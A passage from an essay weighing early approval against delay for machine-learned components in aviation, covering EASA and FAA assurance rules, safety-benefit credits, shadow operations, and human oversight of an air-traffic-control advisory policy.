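Regulators could start certifying learned policies and unsupervised detectors on evidence about the components themselves, or restrict them to uses where the safety claim rests on a conventional safeguard. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that delay has drawbacks. They have a commercial interest, since they work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, but their examples include obstacle detection and earlier warnings of mechanical failure, which could save lives. They fear that separate American and European procedures will make such systems too expensive to introduce. EASA also accepts that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't.

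*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that under Proposed Issue 03, a system's required assurance level could fall by one if the system demonstrably made operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The idea is fair in principle, since a regulator that counts only the harm a system may cause will reject some systems that would prevent more harm than they cause. But an applicant would have to measure the benefit, and for a detector that requires knowing the miss rate. Without ground truth, the miss rate is hard to measure, so a claim of a large safety benefit would be hard to prove.

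The case for waiting is that nobody has agreed on what evidence would be sufficient. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that aviation still has no certification process for AI-based systems, and that EASA sets objectives without specifying the methods for meeting them. The paper also describes Safety Net, a hybrid design that avoids part of the problem. Neural networks can compress the large tables of advice in a system that prevents mid-air collisions, but they introduce errors. Safety Net saves memory while ensuring that the advice stays correct, which is possible because the original table supplies the right answer for every entry. A policy that has learned an unfamiliar task has no such table, so its safeguard can block known dangers but cannot correct every poor decision.

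Some systems have no conventional safeguard, and a human supervisor may be a weak replacement. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is an exercise in building an assurance case for a hypothetical trial in British airspace. A policy trained in simulation recommends turns and altitude changes, and a controller accepts, alters or rejects each one. According to the paper, such a policy has no established route to approval, and controllers who mostly watch a system gradually lose their awareness of the traffic. If the recommendations are nearly always good, the controller may be least prepared for a dangerous one. An assurance case that relies on the controller therefore needs evidence about how well people catch the policy's errors after months of routine use.

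Supporters of early approval can reply that only experience in service will fill the gaps. Proposed Issue 03 apparently allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs without controlling anything and engineers collect its outputs. This suits the gearbox detector well, because the detector can score every recording while inspections continue as before and gradually supply the missing labels. Shadow operations are less informative for a policy, because the records don't include the results of its own decisions. Finding those out requires giving the policy control, preferably in a small area and with an independent brake.

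The two sides are closer in practice than their dispute suggests. The FAA's example is an advisory system whose failure would have minor effects, and EASA begins unsupervised learning at the same level. Where a serious accident is possible, the evidence currently favors restricting learned components to uses with a conventional safeguard, because engineers know how to test a brake or an inspection schedule but do not yet know how to measure a learned component's rare failures reliably. Early approval is reasonable for additions that leave existing precautions in place. An operator who later wants to remove a precaution should have to submit a new safety argument, even if the component has not changed.
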